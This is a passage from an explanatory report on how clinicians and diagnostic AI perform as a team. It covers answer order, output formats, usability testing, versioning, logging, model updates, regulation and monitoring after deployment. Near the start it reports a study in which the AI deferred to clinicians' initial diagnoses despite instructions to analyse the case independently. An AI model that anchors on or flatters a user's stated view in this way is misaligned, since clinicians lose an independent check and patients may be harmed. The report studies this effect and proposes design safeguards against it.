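The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a 3-point one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), though this was one of several secondary comparisons.

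One might also expect the average to differ only slightly, because both groups ended up with much the same information and anchoring on an AI that scores almost 90% usually moves a physician towards the right answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, both the AI and the clinician are right in 680 cases, only the AI in 170, and only the clinician in 70. Suppose clinicians who see the AI first adopt 90% of its corrections but keep only 40% of their own right answers, while those who answer first adopt 80% and keep 60%. The AI-first team gets 680 + 153 + 28 = 861 cases right, and the other team gets 680 + 136 + 42 = 858. But the AI causes 42 new errors in the AI-first team and only 28 in the other.

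Having the clinician answer first also made the AI less independent. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had been given those diagnoses and in 3% when it had not, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the clinician's input.

It would be more reliable for the software to run the AI on the case alone and store its answer before giving it the clinician's. If the clinician also had to answer before seeing the AI's analysis, neither could anchor on the other. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes, but does not test, recording both judgements separately in this way. The proposal is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding in favour of parallel assessments.

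The cases and marking scheme came from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which access to ordinary GPT-4 hardly helped physicians. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the better result, since the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible because their procedure had every physician give the AI the full case. But the participants also differed, with 32% in the earlier trial never having used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. To separate the two explanations, a trial would need to randomise physicians between the ordinary and the customised chatbot.

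*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether it matters if physicians see the AI's output before or after making their own diagnosis. In the experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Final accuracy differed by only about 2 percentage points between the two orders, a difference chance could easily explain. However, seeing the AI first increased the share of "deferential" physicians, by as much as 19 percentage points when the AI gave written explanations.

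This second result is weak evidence of anchoring. Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct just 11.5% of the time, and each physician saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong. If those cases were of average difficulty, roughly three in four physicians would have misdiagnosed all of them even if they had ignored the AI. Each combination of order and format had only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point rise is about four people.

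### What the output contains

The same prediction can reach the clinician in several forms, and each offers a different way of checking it.

| Format | What it offers | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare answer | Something quick to read | The clinician has nothing to check |
| Probability | An indication of how sure to be | It may be poorly calibrated |
| Ranked list | Alternatives to consider | The clinician may not look beyond the list |
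| Highlighted image region | A place to look | It doesn't explain what is wrong there |
| Written explanation | Reasons to compare with the patient's findings | It can sound convincing when the answer is wrong |

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these formats. The study gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

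| Format | AI's own accuracy | Gain over the control group, in points | How often radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning lets radiologists check the AI's logic, while a list of five diagnoses can seem complete and discourage them from considering a sixth. The results for the list fit this idea. But the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step answer was wrong in four, so the last column compares small, partly different sets of cases.

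There is less evidence that radiologists used the reasoning to catch mistakes. They gave the AI's wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis. When the AI's diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was faulty and 90.8% if it was sound. Some of the benefit probably came from the AI being more accurate, as it was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis. In the cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

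Xu and colleagues showed every physician a prediction, either with only a confidence level or with a heat map of the areas that influenced it, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose most with the prediction and confidence level alone, by 25.8 percentage points, and least with written explanations, by 17.7 points. The confidence interval for this 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the plain prediction to 4.4 in favour of the explanation, so the difference could be due to chance. In the melanoma data that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, the gain was also slightly smaller with explanations.

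The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Zewe's MIT news article about it, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that incorrect advice did not mislead clinicians. The figures from 2025 only weakly support this, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time without help have few correct answers that incorrect advice could change. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* more cautiously describes an effect that fades with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

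One clear advantage of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. Physicians who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can better decide when to ask a colleague or order another test.

Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public, who judged whether moles were cancerous. Written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The plain prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. At these rates, explanations give higher average accuracy than the plain prediction when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A trial with a fairly accurate AI can therefore favour a format that does more harm when the AI is wrong.

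### Showing how sure to be

Clinicians can use a probability to decide how much weight to give a prediction, but only if the probability is well calibrated. A risk figure may sway less experienced users more easily. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions with 20 residents, senior residents had about 90% lower odds of automation bias than junior residents, but the size of this difference is very uncertain because the sample was so small.

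Other AI systems can also check the answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average across three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

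If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, the cues raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. For an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, the same effect would raise the average score by less than 1 point, although that could still matter if the errors were dangerous. The warnings may also work less well in practice, because other models may easily detect an error that a researcher inserted but miss one they would have made themselves. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which of them helped.

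Links to sources let clinicians check an AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, saw the AI's answer with its sources, and judged whether each source supported it. They could then revise their answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of the same decisions.

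Checking the sources helped show when the AI was right. It was right on 92.9% of questions where at least two of three physicians found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. But individual physicians gave a missing source too much weight. In 75 disagreements, the physician saw no supporting source and either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right. The physicians' final answers were right in 40 of these cases, while always following the AI would have given 50 right answers. The physicians strongly resisted wrong advice in these cases, but they lost more right answers by rejecting correct advice than they kept by rejecting wrong advice.

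### Requiring a first answer

Some interfaces hide the AI's output until the clinician has entered a diagnosis. Designers call steps like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before accepting a suggestion. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested the idea in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers and found that those who made their own judgment first were less susceptible to misleading advice. Xu and colleagues also recommend this order, and Zewe reports that the AI could then point out other conditions to consider.

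Spitzer and colleagues cite research that favours the opposite order. Diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Both findings can be true, since a person who has committed to an answer is harder to persuade, whether the advice is right or wrong. Having clinicians answer first is therefore most useful when the AI's mistakes would be dangerous and clinicians can often catch them, and least useful when the AI is much more accurate than they are.

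If a doctor sees the AI's analysis only after the patient has gone home, it is also too late to use it to ask another question or examine the patient further. The assistant tested by Cusacovich and colleagues avoided this problem by making suggestions during the consultation, but doctors saw them while still forming an opinion.

Requiring clinicians to give their own answer first takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the AI-second group did not always follow the instructions, for example pasting in the case without their own answers. Excluding them raises that group's average to 723 seconds, 92 seconds longer than with the AI first. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, that adds about half an hour.

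Those six physicians were 14% of their group, and they skipped steps even though they were supervised and paid. Busy clinicians would probably skip steps more often, perhaps by typing a meaningless first answer to reveal the AI's output. At least 95% of each group in the trial said they would use the tool in their daily work, but people who volunteer for a study of AI probably like it more than their colleagues do.

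A hospital could reduce the extra work for clinicians by asking for a first answer only in high-risk cases, or by asking for one click instead of a written diagnosis. It could also add a confirmation step only where an error would be most harmful, such as when a radiologist changes from "biopsy" to "no biopsy" after seeing the AI's output.

### Showing the output less often

Clinicians already know much of what an AI tells them. An interface could ask for the clinician's answer first and show the AI's output only if the two disagree. In the worked example, they would disagree in 240 of the 1,000 cases. If recording a first answer takes 15 seconds and reading an output takes 30, this approach would take 250 minutes for the first answers and 120 for the outputs, a total of 370. Showing every output without asking for a first answer would take 500 minutes.

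This arrangement would make the AI look less accurate than it is. The AI is wrong in 15% of all cases, but it would be wrong in 29% (70 of 240) of the cases where clinicians saw its output. They might start to dismiss it unless the interface also showed how often it had agreed with them. Clinicians would also learn to read silence as agreement, which would falsely reassure them in the 80 cases where both are wrong.

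An AI system can also give no answer when it has too little evidence. The dermatology system that cited its sources found sufficient evidence for only 2,207 of 4,855 benchmark questions, so a version that answered only those would leave more than half unanswered. The interface would have to distinguish "no answer" from "nothing found" so that clinicians don't mistake a missing result for a normal one.

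Alerts need limits because staff stop responding to them when there are too many, which is known as alert fatigue. AHRQ recommends presenting AI output at the right time and with appropriate frequency, but doesn't say how many alerts are too many. The answer depends on how staff respond, as this invented example of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate, shows:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
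| --- | --- | --- |
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms | 147 | 39 |
| Share of alerts staff act on | 50% | 90% |
| Deteriorating patients helped | 9 | 12.6 |

The low threshold flags more of the patients who need help, but fewer of them receive it. It would be better only if staff acted on more than 70% of its alerts, and they would still spend time on false alarms. To tell which threshold is better, a hospital has to measure how often staff act on alerts as well as the AI's sensitivity and specificity, ideally by randomly assigning wards to different thresholds.

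### Training clinicians on the AI's failures

Training could show clinicians examples of cases where a particular AI system tends to fail, since general advice to be careful doesn't help them identify which outputs to doubt. The AI used by Xu and colleagues, for instance, did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but did poorly with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image.

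Such training can backfire even if its examples are accurate. Suppose an AI is unusually unreliable on skin with surgical scars, and clinicians learn to be suspicious of its output there. When they disagree with the AI about these images, the training raises the share of their own right answers that they keep from 60% to 90%, but lowers the share of the AI's right answers that they adopt from 60% to 30%. If clinicians are right in 40 of these disagreements and the AI in 60, the training saves 12 right answers and loses 18. When both shares change by the same amount, as here, more suspicion helps only if clinicians are right in more than half of the disagreements. A trainer therefore needs to know how clinicians perform on the same cases, as well as where the AI fails.

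The evidence for training is thin. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had 60 participants and, like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, no untrained group for comparison. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do before ranking diagnoses for a case with a chatbot's help. Their accuracy improved once they had the chatbot, but this measures the effect of the chatbot, not the lecture.

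A better test of AI training would randomly assign clinicians to a general course or to practice on the AI's real failures, with immediate feedback on each answer. Experiments in other fields suggest that feedback may help human-AI teams. Researchers would then test both groups on new cases, counting how often clinicians avoided the AI's mistakes and how often they rejected advice that would have corrected their own. If researchers counted only the avoided mistakes, a course that made clinicians distrust the AI could look like a success.

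### Usability engineering for medical devices

Medical device makers already have a formal process for finding dangerous interface problems, set out in the international standard IEC 62366-1. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors describes a similar process. For software that marks possible cancers on mammograms, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. The maker writes a use specification, which describes the intended users, patients and surroundings and how the device works. Here, it might describe radiologists who read dozens of screening mammograms an hour in a dark room, with frequent interruptions.
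2. The maker identifies hazard-related tasks, in which a mistake could hurt someone. A radiologist might look at the previous patient's marks, read a score of 7 out of 10 as a 70% risk, or take "not analysed" to mean "nothing found". The FDA uses the term "critical tasks" for those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all.
3. During design, the maker runs formative tests. A few users try sketches or prototypes, and the designers fix the problems they observe and test again.
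4. The maker validates the final design with representative users under realistic conditions. The standard calls this summative evaluation. Observers record errors and near-misses in the critical tasks and ask participants why they happened.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users for the final test. The test has no standard pass rate. The maker has to examine the cause of each serious error and either change the design or justify the remaining risk. In 2022 the FDA proposed varying how much of this evidence makers submit, depending partly on whether the device has critical tasks.

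A test with 15 radiologists is good at finding common problems. If 10% of radiologists would confuse two patients' results, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will. If 5% would, the chance drops to 54%. Even if none of the 15 makes the mistake, the true rate among radiologists could be as high as 18%.

Passing the usability test doesn't show that the device improves diagnosis, because the test mainly checks whether people can operate it safely. A radiologist can complete every task by opening the right patient's file, reading the score correctly and understanding what it means, but still miss the patient's cancer by following a wrong score. The red bar in the nursing study was easy to read, but it made participants' judgements much worse when the prediction was misleading. A usability test also doesn't require a group working without AI, and without one it can't measure how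 much the device improves on the clinician alone.

Users' opinions don't fill this gap. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues found the three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points between formats. A maker that asked users which format they preferred could easily have chosen the ranked list.

Makers can still use the process to look for overreliance, which they should consider under the IMDRF principles. They can treat wrong outputs as a hazard and include some in the formative tests, for instance by leaving an obvious tumour unmarked. If 15 radiologists each saw four wrong outputs, an observed overreliance rate of 30% would have a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points. That is too imprecise to estimate harm to patients, but it may be enough to reject a poor design early. The maker then needs a reader study of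 the final interface to measure both gains. If the maker later adds a written explanation or shows the AI's output at an earlier step, the usability test and the reader study may both need repeating.

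## Software engineering that keeps team performance stable

A reader study measures how clinicians perform with one version of a product, on cases the researchers prepared. The copy a hospital installs may have a different threshold, receive images from another scanner or show its output too late. The study's results may then poorly predict how the hospital's team performs, even though the model is the same.

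Several software engineering practices prevent such differences or make them visible. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2023), expects quality processes to significantly affect how well health AI products perform. Experiments have measured how people's decisions change when an AI's interface or pattern of errors changes. The case for input checks, logging and rollback rests on engineering reasoning. They address faults that would plainly hurt the team's decisions, but how much they help is unknown.

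In a hypothetical example, a product scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of lung cancer and marks suspicious spots on those that score 50 or more. Its maker has tested it in a reader study, and a hospital is about to install it.

### What counts as a version

Developers use version control to record every change to their software, so that they can restore any earlier state. For this product, the record has to cover more than the model:

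| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect on the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Retraining on new scans | New errors on scans where radiologists have learned to trust it |
| Training data | Correcting 500 labels | The next model behaves differently, and without a record nobody knows why |
| Threshold | Raising it from 50 to 60 | An unmarked scan becomes less reassuring |
| Prompt, if a language model explains the result | Asking for five diagnoses instead of one | Radiologists may not look beyond the list |
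| Interface | Moving the score to a separate tab | Radiologists may decide before they see it |

Changing the threshold can change the team's results even if the model stays the same. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show cancer. At a threshold of 50, the AI marks 46 of the scans with cancer and 190 of the 950 without it. At a threshold of 60, it marks 40 with cancer and 95 without. The area under the ROC curve is identical because the model still ranks the scans in the same order. But 10 of the 865 unmarked scans now show cancer (about 1 in 87), compared with 4 of 764 before (1 in 191). If radiologists have learned to read unmarked scans quickly and find only half of the cancers on them, they will miss five of these cancers instead of two.

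The comparison by Spitzer and colleagues showed that the format of the output matters too. The maker should release all these parts together under one version number, such as 3.2, and change it whenever any part changes. If the software stores that number with every output, an investigator can later reconstruct what the radiologist saw. Without that record, the hospital might blame a model installed in April for a cancer missed in March.

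IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft N93, 2026) recommends this kind of traceability, especially for products that differ between sites. A hospital may choose settings from a range the maker has validated, which the draft calls customisation, or the maker may retrain the model on local data, which the draft calls localisation. Two hospitals running release 3.2 could then have different thresholds or even different models, so the stored number has to identify the local settings as well.

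Under the draft, makers should also plan for rollback, a return to an earlier release after a fault. This limits how long the team works with a bad version. If a faulty release causes two extra missed cancers per 1,000 scans and the hospital takes 400 scans a day, restoring the old release within an hour instead of five days prevents about four misses. Engineers need to rehearse the switch, because the old release may not be able to read records the new one has written. They should also run the restored release on a fixed set of scans and check that it gives the same outputs as before.

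### Connecting the product to the hospital

A model usually returns a score even when its input makes no sense. Suppose the product uses the patient's age, but the hospital keeps dates of birth in a field the software doesn't read. The software might treat every age as zero and still produce plausible scores, which radiologists would have no reason to doubt. An input check can reject impossible ages, side views and images from unsupported scanners. When it rejects an input, the screen has to show that the AI has not analysed the scan.

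IMDRF also wants makers to be able to tell whether a fault comes from the model or from the surrounding software. Retraining the model won't correct a software fault such as a wrongly mapped data field.

Delays can remove the benefit of an accurate output. If the product needs five minutes per scan and radiologists report urgent scans within three minutes, it will never help with an urgent scan, even if 90% of its outputs arrive in time overall. The maker should measure the average delay and how often the output appears before the decision, with urgent and routine cases counted separately. If a hospital shows late outputs anyway, it has changed the workflow from concurrent reading to second reading, so results from a study of concurrent reading no longer apply.

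The hospital also needs a plan for when the AI is unavailable. IMDRF lists loss of clinical knowledge through overreliance as a risk, so radiologists may read chest X-rays less well without the AI than they did before they started using it. Staffing may be a bigger problem, because AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings in the MASAI trial. A programme that relied on it would need about 80% more readings to return to standard double reading. Screening can wait a day for a repair, but an emergency department needs staff who can take over immediately.

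### A log that can measure the team

An event log records what the software and the clinician did in each case. For one X-ray, it might contain:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Case and radiologist | 48213, R07 |
| Release | 3.2, local settings B |
| Input check | Passed |
| Radiologist's first answer | No follow-up, 10:41:20 |
| AI output | Score 72, one mark in the left upper lobe |
| Output appeared on screen | 10:41:22 |
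| Final decision | CT scan, 10:42:05 |
| Reference standard | Cancer, confirmed by biopsy on day 23 |

Here, the AI corrected the radiologist's first answer and the radiologist adopted the correction. With many such records, the hospital can calculate the measures defined earlier, depending on which fields it has:

| Fields recorded | Measures available |
| --- | --- |
| AI output and final decision | Agreement fraction |
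| First answer, AI output and final decision | Switch fraction as well |
| AI output, final decision and reference standard | Agreement fraction, accept-on-wrong, reject-on-correct, Q and the gain over the AI |
| All four | All of these, plus relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and an estimate of the gain over the clinician |

The log must record when the output appeared on screen, not only when the model finished. If a correct output arrives after the radiologist has signed the report, an analyst who lacks the display time will count it as advice the radiologist rejected. The hospital might then try to increase radiologists' trust in the AI instead of installing the faster server it needs.

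IMDRF suggests logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, user interactions, model versions and explanations such as heat maps, as far as local law allows. It doesn't specifically mention the clinician's first answer, the final decision or the reference standard, so a manufacturer could log everything listed and still be unable to calculate either gain.

### Silent trials and staged release

A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the AI's output, exposes faults in the connection to the hospital before they can affect patients. Suppose the hospital runs the X-ray product silently on 2,000 scans:

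| | Expected | Silent trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans rejected by the input check | 2% | 9% |
| Outputs ready before the radiologist's report | 98% | 81% |
| Scans marked as suspicious | 24% | 35% |

The engineers might find that portable X-ray machines label their images differently and that a nightly backup slows the server. The extra marks could come from old scars, which are common among this hospital's patients. The maker can fix the first two problems and reconsider the threshold before any radiologist uses the product.

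Judging the AI's accuracy is harder because when the AI marks a scan and the radiologist sees nothing, the patient may never have the CT scan that would show who was right. The hospital could ask a second radiologist to review these scans after the first has signed the report. This would protect patients and help show who was right in some cases, though the trial would no longer be entirely silent for those patients.

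A silent trial can't show how clinicians will react to the AI's output, because it hides the output from them. With the counts in the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the team could score anywhere from 68% to 92%, even with a perfect reference standard, depending on how clinicians settled their disagreements with the AI. A silent trial also can't show whether clinicians understand the output, although the IMDRF draft mentions silent testing as a way to validate usability.

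Next, the hospital lets a few clinicians use the product. It might start with four radiologists, then expand to the whole department and later to sister hospitals. IMDRF says that a phased release across sites can reveal safety problems and differences in performance before full deployment. It also limits the number of patients a fault can affect.

A small first stage of a release will reliably catch only common problems. In 300 scans, a fault that affects 1% of scans has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects 0.1% has only a 26% chance. The first users are often enthusiasts, who may rely on the AI more than their colleagues will. The hospital should decide in advance what would make it pause the release, or it may find reasons to continue whatever happens.

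### When a better AI makes a worse team

Clinicians who use an AI for months may learn where it tends to fail. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call this knowledge a mental model of the AI's error boundary. Their experiments showed that people learn the boundary more easily when it is simple and consistent. An AI that always fails on patients with pacemakers is therefore easier to work with than one that fails equally often but unpredictably.

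An update can invalidate what users know about when an AI is wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure this problem. A shorter paper on the same work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment in which online workers played a game, judging 150 objects with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't learn the task itself. They could only learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

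Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its advice also earned nothing on average.

Halfway through, some players received an update that made Marvin 85% accurate. Players did better when the update only removed errors. When it also introduced new ones, they did worse than players who kept the old version, because they had to relearn which cases Marvin got wrong.

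A player who knew exactly where the old Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents per object. If all the new version's errors fell on objects where the player had learned to trust Marvin, the same strategy would earn only 0.2 cents.

To measure this before release, Bansal and colleagues run both versions on the same cases and calculate:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

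Suppose the maker of the X-ray product tests an update on 1,000 past scans:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The compatibility is 800 / 850, or 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with these accuracies it couldn't be below 86%, and it would be 88% if the two versions' errors were unrelated. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracies. It also treats all new errors alike, so the maker should check how many of the 50 are missed cancers.

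A radiologist who knew exactly which kinds of scan the old version gets wrong would read those 150 scans without its help and accept its answer on the other 850. If the radiologist got 80% of the 150 right, the team would score 850 + 120 = 970, or 97%. The new version gets 50 of the other 850 scans wrong, so if the radiologist kept the same habits after the update, the team would score 800 + 120 = 920, or 92%, even though the AI's accuracy has risen from 85% to 88%. No real radiologist knows an AI's weaknesses this precisely, so the actual loss would probably be smaller.

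For clinicians, a rollback is also an update. Once radiologists have adapted to the new version, returning to the old one brings back 80 errors they no longer expect.

Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates with real hospital data. To predict deaths in hospital, they trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000. With logistic regression, the area under the curve rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%. With a neural network, the area rose from 0.71 to 0.84 and compatibility was 76%. No clinicians took part. Most updates don't involve 25 times as much data, so these scores are probably not typical of commercial products.

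Developers can train a model to avoid new errors by adding a penalty:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. With λ set to 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right adds twice as much to the loss as the same mistake on any other case. In the simulations, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little drop in performance, but very high compatibility could make the new model noticeably worse.

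The game is good evidence that an incompatible update can hurt a team, but not of how much it would hurt a hospital's team. Players had no expertise and learned immediately whether each decision was right. A radiologist may spot a new error without help, but may also wait weeks for a biopsy result and take much longer to learn when the updated system errs. Slow feedback also means that the radiologist may have known little about the old version's errors, in which case the update would probably do less harm.

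A later paper, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), proposes that developers tell users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Developers could do this with each update to show what has changed, for example by warning that the new version finds more small tumours but misses more of those behind the heart. *Navigating AI Errors*, published in July 2026, notes that few earlier studies had compared error patterns.

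If an update's new errors cluster in one type of case, the maker should test the update in a reader study with clinicians who have used the old version. Newcomers have no habits from that version, so testing only them could lead the maker to approve an update that harms existing teams.

### Rules on changing a device

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for changes that need its review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Because AI products change more often than most hardware, the agency proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019. The maker's plan describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each.

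The FDA first finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*). The August 2025 version also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

How well a plan protects the team depends on its tests. If the plan only requires the new model to be at least as accurate as the old one, the update in the example above would pass. The maker could add a limit on new errors, such as 1% of cases, which the example update would fail because it makes new errors in 5% of cases. The maker could also require a reader study for any change to the threshold, the prompt or the display.

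The FDA's broader draft guidance from January 2025, which covers AI devices from design to maintenance, is still not final. The FDA put it on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which is for documents it publishes if resources permit, and then moved it up to the 2027 priorities that Taylor reported.

The IMDRF's N93 is also still a draft, dated April 2026. The forum took comments until 11 July and will consider them before publishing a final version. N93 is neither regulation nor guidance, so each country can decide how much of it to apply. It covers eight steps in a device's life, from planning to withdrawal, and recommends that makers of decision aids consider studies of the human-AI team's performance and safety.

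N93 asks makers to tell users about each update and whether it needed regulatory approval, but doesn't ask them to check whether the update fails on cases the old version got right. Its example of a measure for the human-AI team is user satisfaction, which is a poor choice because users' opinions may not reflect differences in accuracy.

### When a supplier can change the model

Many new medical products use a general language model from another company. If the supplier changes the model, the product can behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. IMDRF lists this as a risk and advises makers to examine a supplier's version history, how often it updates its models and how long it promises to support them. A change control plan covers changes the maker has planned, so it is little help with unannounced ones. In October 2026, US and British regulators were still working on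 frameworks for generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

The maker can reduce the risk by paying for access to a fixed version of the model and requiring notice before the supplier withdraws it. The product's output can still change, because the supplier may alter a safety filter, and a product that searches the medical literature will find different articles over time.

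Regular tests can reveal such changes. Suppose the maker runs the same 500 cases every night. An unchanged model may answer about ten of them differently from one night to the next, with roughly as many answers improving as getting worse. If 40 right answers become wrong one night and 15 wrong answers become right, something has probably changed, and the maker can switch the feature off while it investigates.

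The test set should include cases in which a clinician has already suggested a wrong diagnosis, because the models that Lopez and colleagues tested differed widely in how easily such suggestions misled them. Without such cases, a developer who replaces one model with another could see similar scores and miss a large difference in how often the AI catches a clinician's mistake.

Suppliers eventually withdraw old models, so a maker can't postpone an update indefinitely. If a reader study takes six months and the supplier gives three months' notice, the maker will have to release the new version untested or leave hospitals without the product. The maker should therefore start testing a replacement before the supplier announces a withdrawal date.

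## Monitoring the team after deployment

A hospital can run the same release of an AI product for two years and still see its team get worse. Its patients may change, or its clinicians may stop checking the output or lose some of their ability to work without the product. Rerunning the model on a fixed set of cases would not detect these changes.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in everyday use (Mondaq, 2025). It said that changes in clinical practice, patients and hospital infrastructure can alter performance, as can users' behaviour and the way a system fits into their work (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*).

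### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement or override rate | Clinicians are following the AI more or less often | Whether patients are better off |
| Time per case | The AI is adding or saving work | Whether faster work is efficient or careless |
| Review of disagreements | Who was right when the clinician overruled the AI | Mistakes the two share |
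| Delayed outcomes, such as biopsies and return visits | Mistakes that later came to light | Recent mistakes, and those in patients who never return |
| Random sample of cases without AI | Clinicians' current unaided accuracy | How good they would be if they had never used AI |

Reviewing only the cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed is popular because there are few of them, but it misses most of the errors. In the worked example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the team made 176 errors. The clinician overruled the AI in 110 cases and was wrong in 68 of them. In the other 108 errors, the final decision matched a wrong AI output, so a committee that reviewed only the overrides would miss them. If the committee also reviewed a random 100 of the cases where the final decision matched the AI, it would find about 12 more errors and could estimate how many the rest contained.

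When a clinician overrides an AI's recommendation, neither is necessarily wrong. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 461 virtual urgent care visits in which the AI's initial recommendations matched the physician's final ones 56.8% of the time. Reviewers preferred the AI's recommendation in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%. Assuming they rated matching recommendations equally, they preferred neither in about a quarter of the disagreements. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the study excluded cases in which the AI had low confidence, so the AI's lead may be exaggerated.

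Reading time is also ambiguous. If radiologists' average reading time falls from three minutes to two, they may be using the AI's marks efficiently, or they may have stopped looking elsewhere on the scan. A rise in missed findings outside the marks would suggest the second explanation.

A hospital needs the sample of cases decided without AI to measure directly how much the AI improves on the clinician alone. It could switch the AI off for a random 5% of cases, but if AI raises accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, 200 cases without it will contain about 15 extra wrong decisions. Clinicians could instead record an unaided decision, then open the AI's output and correct any mistake before it affects the patient. They may take less care over the first answer, though, as in a reader study. Replaying old cases, as Khosravi and Huo propose, also avoids the risk to patients.

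### Three reasons for a rising agreement rate

Suppose the agreement rate in the worked example rises from 89% to 91%. The table shows three possible causes, each with invented numbers that produce this rise.

| | Before | Better AI | Growing overreliance | Easier cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 89% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| AI alone | 85.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
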